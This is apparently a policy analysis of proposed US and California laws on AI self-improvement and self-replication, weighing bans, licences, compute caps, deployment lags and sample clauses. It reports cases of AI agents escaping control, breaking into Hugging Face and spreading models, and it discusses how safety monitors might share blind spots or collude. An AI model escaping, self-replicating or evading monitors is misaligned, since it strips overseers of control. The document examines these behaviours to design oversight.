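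The thresholds still do some good because they make companies collect evidence and give employees and outsiders a definition to hold them to. They also led Anthropic to admit something it might otherwise have kept private. It did so in a prospectus, where a misleading statement can lead investors to sue, shortly after outsiders had examined the data. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until someone has that power, companies can recognize that they have crossed a threshold and choose not to act.

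## American bills to ban or slow self-improvement

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, no American law required it to slow down. Several proposals from federal and California lawmakers would ban recursive self-improvement or pause the work that leads to it. Others would allow it but limit its speed or require closer supervision.

| Measure | Main effect on self-improvement | Status |
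|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Bans it until a federal agency approves | Planned; only a summary was public at the end of September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Pauses all advanced development, then bans superintelligence permanently | Unveiled on 23 September |
| White House accord | None stated in press summaries | Six companies signed on 29 September; voluntary |
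| California SB 11 | Moratorium | Introduced on 7 December |
| California AB 1 | Requires companies to assess it as a catastrophic risk | Introduced on 7 December |
| California SB 27 | Caps research compute and delays the use of new models in research | Introduced on 7 December |

### Khanna's ban until an agency approves

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans the most direct federal ban. CNBC reported on a summary of his bill on 28 September, and *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) gives the details. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that, without human involvement, change their own basic goals or the controls used to confine them and switch them off. Each activity would stay illegal until federal safeguards were in place and an agency had approved it.

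Some of these prohibitions would hinder developers much more than others. No company needs a model that can alter its own shutdown mechanism, but several are counting on models to help design their successors. How much current research the bill would stop depends on its definition of self-improvement. If the definition covers only a closed loop without human decisions, Anthropic could keep letting AI lead a quarter of its research as long as people approved each new model.

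A new federal agency would license the training of frontier models as well as their deployment. It could refuse permission before a model existed, whereas most company policies take effect only after tests on a finished or nearly finished model. The agency would also decide when self-improvement could resume, which Brakel's call for a limit had not specified.

The ban would continue by default. If Congress passed the bill but took three years to set up the agency, self-improvement would stay illegal throughout, regardless of what researchers had learned. People who think the danger is grave may see this as an advantage, because it would give companies a reason to help get the agency running.

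Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, and so would those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. But the deployment offence would cover self-improvement inside a company only if "deploy" includes internal use.

Khanna would address copying indirectly. The agency would set standards for sealed test environments, air gaps (physical separation from other networks) and kill switches, and add controls to stop models from escaping onto the internet. These measures fit the incidents of summer 2026 better than a ban on self-replication would, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face never copied their weights.

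According to Stan, Khanna based the bill on talks with AI safety non-profits, including METR, Palisade and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on requests from AI executives. Khanna also wants independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory who report directly to the agency, and he wants to require companies to have liability insurance before they release a model. Insurance may work poorly here because insurers have no record of past losses from which to price a catastrophe and could not pay for one.

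### Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want to ban superintelligence, however a company develops it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

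The Sanders and Casar bill does not mention self-improvement or copying. It would ban building superintelligence, even through human research alone. During a temporary pause, companies would also have to stop all development of advanced AI, including self-improvement and research that people do themselves, until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and a review process. After the pause, the bill itself would not prohibit models from improving themselves if they stayed below the superintelligence threshold.

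The first definition sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The Associated Press report on the bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), describes a system that exceeds human ability, but under the sponsors' own summary a system only has to match it. The sponsors also do not specify whether they mean the ability of an average person or of leading experts. If they mean an average person, some models already on sale arguably qualify. Companies could then have to delete products that people use every day, because the agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

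Individuals who tried to get around the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly apt, because researchers may learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, whereas someone who builds a bomb knows what it is. The penalty would be easier to defend if a prosecutor had to prove that the defendant knew the model would fall under the pause or the ban.

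Cappelletti reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Any federal bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced. Other members are still drafting bills, and on 19 November three House members released an outline for a bipartisan one, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

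### The White House accord

President Trump preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he and six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has little overlap with the Sanders bill, despite its name. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence".

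Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists internal monitoring as a fourth layer and notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Neither summary mentions self-improvement or self-replication. As they describe it, the accord covers how a company supervises itself but sets no limit on what its models may do, so a company could adopt all four layers and keep automating its research as fast as before.

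In this respect the accord seems weaker than the Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023, which covered models' capacity to copy themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president openly favoured working with AI companies over regulating them.

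The accord does set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors would produce useful evidence if they examined how much research a company's models do and who approves that research. But the companies hire the auditors, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that an auditor could order a company to stop.

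### A moratorium and a safety bill in California

California lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December, the first day of their 2027–28 session, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. Such a law could punish a developer whose model copied itself to outside computers, even if nobody had told it to.

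SB 11 is the bluntest of the bills. Mowshowitz (2026) calls it "an outright moratorium" in *RTFB*, a commentary on the new legislation. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, presumably the same measure. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a temporary ban can be complete while it lasts. As with Khanna's bill, whether SB 11 stops very little or a great deal will depend on what it counts as self-improvement.

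Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53, a 2025 state law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill would add self-improvement to the catastrophic risks that the law covers, but would not forbid it. Developers would have to assess and address such risks before they use a model internally, not only before they release it. This is an advance on the EU's AI Act, which exempts much of what a company does before a model reaches the market.

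Parts of AB 1 would apply to every company that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The strictest duties would apply only to those that also spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). These companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose a lenient one, which it might be able to do under the White House accord.

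The state Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes, could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), Bauer-Kahan wants the state to be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high". Under AB 1, a company could begin self-improvement without permission and would have to stop only if an official ordered it to.

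Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the existing law's reporting threshold. But a 24-hour limit that ran from discovery would not have shortened the eleven days OpenAI took to start investigating its agents' escape, because such a limit applies only after a company notices that something is wrong.

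In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits.

### How SB 27 would slow research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would leave self-improvement legal but limit how fast a company could pursue it. State Senator Josh Becker and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented it as a set of "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors, but it openly discusses the bill's faults in a detailed study, *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

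The limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research, including compute and pay, in the past twelve months. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories. A university or small company that lets AI agents run its experiments would face neither limit.

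One limit is a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier research, which includes training models, running experiments and running the AI agents that do the work. If the cap didn't count the agents, a company could give up some experiments and use the chips to run a million more AI researchers.

The other is a deployment lag, much like the waiting period that Amodei has proposed. The wait starts from the last change to a new model's weights. Until it ends, the company may train the model further, test it, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The second prohibition stops a company from having the model write up a better training method for people to carry out.

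| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The compute cap and the deployment lag |
| July 2027 | The Office of Emergency Services' power to impose further limits |
| 1 October 2028 | Compulsory independent verification of companies' reports |

From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could slow progress in other ways and require companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety. According to Mowshowitz, its powers could extend to absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. These conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders, but meeting them takes time, and the bill was introduced because AI research may soon move faster than officials do.

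Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among safety, research and customers. The reports would describe the capabilities of their frontier models and include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to gather similar evidence.

A company that broke the rules could face a court order and a daily fine for each violation. Only the attorney general could bring a case. The maximum daily fine is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million at $1 million a day, or about 0.7% of revenue. If the percentage were 0.1%, the maximum fine for the same violation would be $50 million a day, or more than $18 billion over the year.

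### An example with an invented cap and lag

The bill also leaves the cap and the length of the lag blank, so all the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the cap is 40% and the lag is 90 days. A company uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research, 30 for customers and 10 for safety. On 1 April 2027 it has to cut its research compute by a third, to 40 units.

Research would probably slow by less than a third at first. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and labour stays the same, a one-third cut in experiments slows research on methods by about 18%. But AI agents also need chips, so if they did nearly all the research, their number would have to fall by a third too, and research would slow by a third.

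The company could keep all 60 units of research compute by adding 50 units for customers, since 60 is 40% of 150. If its total compute doubled every year, it would reach 150 units in about seven months. It could then use 60 units for research again, though that is still less than it would have had without a cap. The regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research compute steady. The San Francisco Focal reports that the office would adjust the caps quarterly, which seems about often enough.

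Now suppose the company finishes a new model on 1 April. It can sell the model the next day, but its researchers have to wait until 30 June to use it for frontier research. If the company retrains the model on 15 May to correct a fault, the wait starts again and ends on 13 August. The company would presumably keep an unchanged copy, which its researchers could still use from 30 June.

How much the lag slows progress depends on how quickly models can build their successors. Assume that the company makes each generation only with the help of the one before:

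| Time to build a successor | Time with a 90-day lag | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 270 days | 1.5 times |
| 30 days | 120 days | 4 times |
| 10 days | 100 days | 10 times |

These slowdowns are upper bounds, because the company could keep working with older models while it waited. Still, the table shows why Lifland and colleagues want both a cap and a lag. A cap reduces research as soon as it takes effect, while a lag has little effect until AI research is nearly automated, when the effect becomes large.

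### Ways around SB 27

Lifland and colleagues object most to an exemption for smaller models. Neither limit covers models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so a company could automate its research with those instead. They think methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model just under that threshold to outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow.

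Whether they are right depends on the length of the lag and the size of the models. Suppose that better methods make compute 27 times as useful in a year, the rate in Anthropic's example of progress at double speed. In three months, methods would then improve by a factor of about 2.3. A new model just under the line could match a three-month-old one trained with 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, but matching one trained with 10²⁶ would take a little over eight months of progress. At this rate, the exemption would weaken a long lag the most, and a short lag would still work for a company's largest models. Training the small model on a larger model's outputs could narrow the gap considerably, though.

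Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. SB 27 would bind only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, so the change raises little of the usual concern that rules on small models can affect hospitals and shopkeepers.

The billion-dollar test has a similar loophole, because it counts only research on models above 10²⁵ operations. A company that spent $1.5 billion on research, $600 million of it on smaller models, would have $900 million of relevant spending and would escape the cap.

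Developers can also manipulate the measurement of compute, because the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half its identical chips for research and half for customers. Measured by what the chips could do at full speed, research takes up 50% of its compute. But if the research chips actually run at 40% of full speed and the customer chips at 10%, research accounts for 80% of the operations performed. The company would report 50%. Companies with many types of chip can manipulate the figure even more, because they can also choose which chips to give to research.

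A developer could also let other people do the research. A start-up could use a frontier company's newest model for AI research from the day it went on sale. That work would not count against the company's cap, and would presumably count as serving customers, which would make the company's research share look smaller. The frontier company could then buy the start-up or read its papers. A ban on all AI research by customers would close this gap, but it would also restrict the many researchers outside the largest companies, including those who work on safety.

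For the first eighteen months, the state would have little means of catching any of this. Companies would not have to get their reports verified until October 2028, and Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to do its own audits before then. If both bills passed, AB 1 could partly make up for this, because evaluators already inside a company might notice its researchers using a model too early. But the state would have to give them that task and access to the relevant records.

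The last problem is timing. Lifland and his co-authors forecast that AI will be able to do the work of the best human researchers during 2027, and one of them expects this as early as May, a month after the limits would start. They write that the law might, "quite optimistically", gain a year. Even an April start may be too ambitious, because an ordinary California statute takes effect no earlier than the January after it passes. Starting in April 2027 would normally require an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses.

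### The objections so far

In the first days, reactions came mainly from people who already worried about AI. Most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were favourable, including comments from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But those employees were speaking for themselves, and a company may well oppose a bill that its researchers like. Newsweek reports that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. Microsoft has also called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, but neither statement endorses a compute cap.

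The most specific criticism came from the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who thought AB 1 seemed good but worried about that cap, which would limit research to a fraction of a company's compute. Such a limit affects companies unequally. Under the hypothetical 40% cap, an established company that uses 60% of its compute for research would have to give up a third of its research compute. A newer company with few customers might use 90%, and it would have to give up more than half or find customers for the spare chips. A fixed ceiling on research compute would avoid this, but it would be hardest on whichever company had the most chips and would need frequent revision as chips improved.

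Another common complaint is that safety rules protect large companies from competition. Mowshowitz anticipates this and replies that both bills meaningfully restrict only the frontier laboratories. He is mostly right about small start-ups, which would gain an advantage from being exempt. But the complaint is partly valid for a company just above the billion-dollar threshold, which would face the same percentage cap as rivals with many times its compute.

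Officials could also use the powers badly. Mowshowitz says that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He says he now accepts this risk because self-improvement could be less than a year away. His support therefore depends heavily on that forecast. Someone who expects another decade of gradual progress would have good reason to prefer AB 1, which would gather evidence and give the state an emergency brake without slowing anyone from the start.

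California also can't negotiate with China or impose export controls, so SB 27 would slow the companies it covers whether or not their foreign rivals slowed down. Khanna, by contrast, would have the federal government seek enforceable agreements and use export controls to deter Chinese developers, and Sanders and Casar would make it national policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. SB 27's supporters answer that the delay would give the federal government and other countries time to agree on something more durable, which is possible, though the past year gives little reason to count on it.

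### The federal drafts that could override California

Congress could block much of this state legislation before it has any effect. A Republican and a Democrat in the House released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Newsweek, the override would last three years after enactment. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's bills appeared.

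SB 27 would be an obvious target, since a cap on research compute regulates almost nothing but development. The same is true of a moratorium on self-improvement. Part of AB 1 might survive, because a rule about releasing a model to the public covers more than development. The state's power to suspend training probably would not survive. If Congress passed the draft in the summer of 2027, California could not enforce the overridden provisions until the summer of 2030. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, those three years would include the whole period in which a speed limit could do the most good.

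*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would also override state AI laws, but in exchange would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This power could protect people better than a patchwork of state laws, provided it covered models that companies use only for their own research.

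The California bills have better prospects within the state. Bonta sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27, and the Assembly's speaker co-authors AB 1. Mowshowitz notes that the bills follow recommendations in a recent report from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration. Both Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, back new AI rules, according to The San Francisco Focal, although that does not commit Becerra to sign a compute cap. The legislature will begin work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, less than three months before SB 27's limits are due to start.

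## How the prohibition could be worded

A company deciding whether it may run an experiment needs to know whether a rule applies to it, what the rule forbids, and what happens if it breaks the rule. Most of the texts since 2017 leave at least one of these points open. In the table, Anthropic's policy represents the company frameworks, and Khanna's planned federal bill represents the moratoriums.

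| Text | Who is bound | Act or ability covered | Threshold | What human approval permits | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principle 22 | Nobody named | Systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves | Possible rapid increase in quality or quantity, undefined | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| G7 code | Developers of the most advanced systems, if they choose | Risks from models copying themselves or training other models | None | Not mentioned | Nothing in law |
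| Beijing statement | Nobody named; covers every AI system | Ability to copy or improve itself | For new systems, "similar or greater" ability | Both acts, if a person also assists | Nothing in law |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Ability to automate its research, or a faster pace of progress | Replacing all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubled progress | Leadership may let development continue | No outside penalty |
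| SB 27 | Developers with over $1 billion of frontier research a year and a model above 10²⁵ operations | Research compute above a cap; early use of a new model in research | Percentage and number of days still blank | Nothing extra | Court orders and daily fines |
| Khanna's bill | Developers of frontier models | Recursive self-improvement; models changing their own goals or shutdown controls | None in the summary | Nothing until a federal agency also approves | Criminal penalties for some acts |

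The texts differ most in how they treat human approval. The Beijing scientists accept copying if humans approve it and assist. Under SB 27, a company that exceeds its cap breaks the law even if its chief executive approved every experiment.

### Ability, act, outcome or input

Suppose that in March a company trains a model that can copy itself. In June the model copies itself to a stranger's server, and in September the copies disrupt a hospital's network. The company would break a ban on the ability in March, a ban on the act in June, and a ban on the outcome in September.

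A ban on the ability to self-replicate gives the most warning, but a company may not yet know what its model can do, and the skills involved are mostly ones that customers pay for. Even so, Microsoft has recommended legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, according to Newsweek. A ban on the act of self-replication is easier to apply because investigators can look for a copy, although by the time they find one it may be too late to remove the others.

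California's bill on criminal liability for models that escape human control is a rule about outcomes. Such a rule lets each company choose its own precautions, and no court has to decide what "self-replication" means. But it deters only companies that expect to be caught, and it doesn't help if the damage is permanent. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the Sanders and Casar bill as a permanent ban. In practice, that bill bans an ability rather than an outcome, since a system would qualify by what it can do.

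SB 27 instead restricts the chips and time that go into research. The San Francisco Focal describes its cap as applying to computing power for self-improvement, but Lifland and colleagues describe it as covering all frontier research, including experiments that people design and run. The wider version slows some harmless work, but nobody has to decide which of thousands of experiments count as self-improvement.

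For self-replication, it seems best to prohibit the act itself, because a developer gives up little by keeping its agents off other people's computers. Self-improvement has no comparably clear moment at which something goes wrong, so it is more practical to limit the inputs or the deployment of a new model.

### Intent or effect

A rule based on intent, like the Asilomar principle, would miss most of what has gone wrong so far. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its model tests adequately. According to The San Francisco Focal, he said OpenAI had since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks. He alleges carelessness, which a law against systems "designed to" escape would not cover.

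A rule based only on effect would be harsh, because a small firm could take every reasonable precaution and still be liable if its agent found a flaw that no one knew about. Legislators often deal with this problem in a way that would also suit AI: they reserve prison for people who acted knowingly, while anyone who fails to take reasonable care can face a fine or a court order.

### What counts as "itself"

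If a law covered only exact copies, an agent could avoid it by changing a single weight. A sensible rule therefore has to cover modified versions too, and the drafter must decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new one.

Early versions of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had no workable test for when a modified model became a new one. A later version counted a fine-tuned copy (one trained further) as a version of the original unless the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. That test would work fairly well for escaped copies, since an agent on stolen or rented machines could hardly do that much training.

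Comparing weights would not work for distillation, because the new model can have a different size and design, and its weights need not resemble the original's. A drafter could compare behaviour instead, but that could miss a distilled model that writes worse prose than the original yet spreads just as well.

It seems better to define prohibited copying by whether the new model can start further copies, whatever its ancestry. This definition also covers an agent that spreads a different model from its own, as GLM-5.2 did in the experiment on imitation household devices. Ancestry matters even less for self-improvement, because a company's research speeds up just as much whether its agents build a successor from scratch or retrain a copy of themselves.

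### What makes approval real

Suppose research agents propose 2,000 changes a day to a company's training programs. One reviewer working eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each. Giving every change five minutes would take 21 reviewers, and the company would face constant pressure to employ fewer.

Ginns and colleagues suggest sorting the work by risk before it begins. Routine actions could go ahead without delay. Anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the company trains its next model or the tests used to evaluate it, would need a written case and a person's approval. If 98% of the 2,000 changes were routine, one reviewer would have 12 minutes for each of the other 40.

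Much then depends on which changes are classed as routine. Suppose reviewers also check a random 5% of routine changes and recognise every harmful one they see. If the routine group contains ten harmful changes, the reviewers have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that day. If it contains only one, the chance is 5%. Random checks therefore work reasonably well against repeated misconduct but poorly against a single serious change, so changes to the tests should never count as routine.

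Even with enough time, a reviewer cannot properly check an AI system's work if they know only what the system reports about it. A law could require approval from a named person who has the power to refuse and sees some evidence from a source other than the system. It could also limit how long an approval lasts. Otherwise a company could approve "all improvements during 2027" on 1 January, and the system could improve itself all year without further human review.

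### Defining self-improvement in the California bills

A drafter has to decide whether to define recursive self-improvement as happening without human involvement. Two articles in the San Francisco Focal differ on this, though their definitions are journalists' paraphrases, not statutory text. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) defines it as the capability of AI to improve itself "without human intervention". The outlet's article on SB 27 defines it as AI systems building more capable successors, without any condition about human involvement. Under the first definition, a company could continue almost all its present research by having someone approve each step. Under the second, AI that leads a quarter of a company's research on its next model might already qualify.

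Whether to define self-improvement broadly or narrowly depends on what the law requires when the definition is met. AB 1 requires developers to assess self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so a broad definition would mostly lead to more assessments. A narrow definition would be worse, because companies could skip the assessment while their research was still only partly automated, when a warning would be most useful.

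SB 11 would impose a moratorium, so a broad definition could stop ordinary work. The article on the two bills describes what is presumably the same bill, by Senator Jerry McNerney, as a temporary pause on "the development of recursive self-improvement technology". If the bill's text is similar, it could apply to engineers who build tools for automated research, even if nobody switches the tools on, and to a safety researcher who builds a small closed loop to study how one fails. A moratorium needs a narrower definition than AB 1 does, with an exception for contained safety research. The texts may well change before either bill passes. Mowshowitz endorses AB 1 because he expects legislators to fix its technical issues.

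Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, asks how to tell routine development from true self-improvement and, separately, which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. A configuration is the whole arrangement around a model, including what the model may change and who can stop it. Separating the two questions is helpful because the same model can be safe in one configuration and dangerous in another.

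For example, an agent might search for better training settings on a fixed set of chips, using tests it can't alter, while people decide whether to adopt the results. Most engineers would call this routine. If the company then lets the agent rewrite the tests and adopt the winning model, the agent is no more capable, but the case for stronger safeguards is much better. A law based on such permissions would also be easier to apply than one based on ability, since a company knows which permissions it has given.

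### Two sample clauses

The following clauses are illustrations and come from no bill. A first attempt at a rule on copying might be:

An illustrative first draft could read: "No one may operate an AI system that copies its own weights to another computer and runs them there without a person's approval."

A matching rule on self-improvement might be:

An illustrative first draft could read, "No one may use an AI system to improve itself, or to build a more capable AI system, without a person's approval."

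Both sound reasonable, but they work badly in ordinary cases.

| Case | Copying clause | Self-improvement clause |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud operator's software starts more instances when demand rises | Arguably forbidden, though harmless | Not covered |
| A backup that nobody runs | Allowed | Not covered |
| A coding agent edits its own tools | Not covered | Forbidden, though usually harmless |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Not covered, even if the small model can spread | Not covered if the new model is weaker |
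| An agent runs a training experiment | Forbidden if it starts from its own weights on another machine | Depends on the result |
| Testers check whether a model can replicate | Allowed, with no precautions required | Not covered |

The training experiment shows the worst fault in the self-improvement clause. When an agent starts a training run without approval, the run is illegal only if the new model turns out better, which nobody can know until the run ends. The copying clause has a more dangerous fault because a criminal's order to spread counts as a person's approval. It would also allow an agent to fill other people's computers with copies of a different model.

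In a revised version, the copying clause depends on who owns the destination computer and whether someone can stop the copy:

> *This is a revised illustration.* The operator of an AI agent must take reasonable care to prevent it from starting an AI model on any computer, unless the computer's owner has agreed to this use and a named person has a record of the copy and can stop it. This applies to any model that can start further copies, including the agent's own model. Anyone who deliberately causes an agent to break this rule commits a crime.

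Automatic scaling is now legal, because the company has the right to use the machines, keeps a record of the instances and can stop them. Agents can run training experiments on machines that their company has set aside for this, and testers can study replication on their own computers if they keep a working off switch. Backups and edits to an agent's tools remain outside the rule. Distillation is legal, but an agent may not copy a distilled model onto a stranger's server if the model can spread. The criminal's approval no longer counts, since consent has to come from the victim. Because the rule requires a record, it also prohibits agents from secretly starting copies of themselves on their own company's chips.

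The revised clause still does not cover an agent that runs ordinary programs on other people's servers while its weights stay on their original servers, as happened at Hugging Face. Laws against hacking are better suited to that case, although they often require intent. The clause also permits a company to publish the weights of a model that can copy itself. Legislators who want to forbid such publication should do so separately.

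For self-improvement, the revision drops the attempt to define it:

> *Illustration, revised.* A large developer must not use a new frontier model or agent, except to test it, until a named person has approved it. That person must have the power to refuse, enough time to decide, and test results from people outside the development team. A modified model or agent counts as new once it scores more than 10% higher on the regulator's tests of AI research than when a person last approved it.

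This applies however the developer made the model, so no one has to measure how much of the work AI did. An agent can edit its own tools and run experiments, but it can't deploy a much better version of itself. The 10% is measured from the last approval because small gains add up. Ten edits that each raise the score by 4% would raise it by 48% in total. A distilled model needs approval only if it is itself a frontier model. The clause does not affect scaling, backups or replication tests.

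The clause has two weaknesses. First, a company might automate its research with models just too small to count as frontier models, which is also Lifland and colleagues' main objection to SB 27. The regulator could define a frontier model by its test scores instead of its training compute, but companies would then have a reason to make their models score badly. Second, the clause doesn't limit how quickly one model can follow another. If a company's models could build a successor every week, a diligent person could approve 52 generations in a year, each after only a few days of testing.

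### The case for supervised self-improvement

Ginns and colleagues make the best case for allowing self-improvement under supervision. They argue that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction accepts it and others can verify that they comply. No such agreement is in sight, so they want a system that keeps people in control if self-improvement happens anyway. They also point out that regulation in fields like nuclear power, aviation and finance has relied on people being able to understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible. Self-improvement would undermine all three, so existing rules can't simply be extended to it.

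In one proposed design, the AI system that does the research works in a sealed environment and can affect the outside world only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model. It permits only operations that people have approved in advance, records all actions and can stop any of them.

A monitoring model from the same company checks each action before it happens. Ginns and his co-authors acknowledge that this monitor may have the same blind spots as the research model or collude with it. They therefore add a monitor from a different AI company. This monitor must approve everything that isn't routine, and it reports to an outside review panel. Any monitor can freeze the work, but only a person on the outside panel can restart it. A person must also approve the creation or promotion of every successor.

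The designers tested their design on five imagined incidents, each based on something AI systems have done in real experiments. It stopped three before they took effect. That is a fairly modest result for a test they set themselves, and the design is meant for more capable systems than the existing ones the incidents were based on.

False alarms could be a serious problem. If agents take 100,000 actions a day and the monitors wrongly freeze one in 10,000, the outside panel would have to deal with ten wrongful freezes a day. A company losing hours to each would press for less sensitive monitors. Competition would also make companies reluctant to adopt the system. The paper accepts that a company would have to be willing, or legally required, to let a rival's model watch its research. If a law is needed, the lack of a worldwide agreement is a problem for supervision as well as for a moratorium,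 because unsupervised companies in other countries could go faster.

Supervision still has an important advantage over a ban when some countries haven't agreed. Companies in a country that requires supervision lose some speed, but they don't have to stop while their rivals carry on, and they can keep automating safety research. Requiring universal agreement also seems too strict for a short pause, since companies with a lead could pause on their own without falling behind.

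### A ban, a licence or a speed limit

A ban is the easiest of these to explain, and it is probably right for copying onto other people's computers, because legitimate companies would lose so little. A ban on self-improvement makes most sense to those who think a closed loop could quickly become impossible to stop and supervision would fail. A licence, as in Khanna's plan, lets an agency approve an application once it has enough evidence, but it is hard to decide what evidence would be enough. Without a clear standard, a cautious agency would refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, and a weaker one would approve any application in which it found no fault. Licensing therefore depends on the quality of the available safety tests, and at present no one can reliably show that a much more capable successor will be safe.

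A speed limit does not require that proof. Under SB 27, California's emergency services office could also tighten the limits if it found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, according to The San Francisco Focal. But SB 27's limits would still allow a company that stayed under its cap and waited the required number of days to let AI systems make every decision about their successors. The waiting rule may also be hard to enforce as it stands, because two engineers could easily disagree about whether a model's suggestion had "materially" improved a training process. Lifland and colleagues support the bill but find its definition of the wait "somewhat vague".

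Speed limits and supervision make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A required wait gives the person who approves a successor time to examine it, and required approval prevents a slow but fully automatic loop. California's legislators may be able to combine the two, since McNerney has introduced another measure that would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators.

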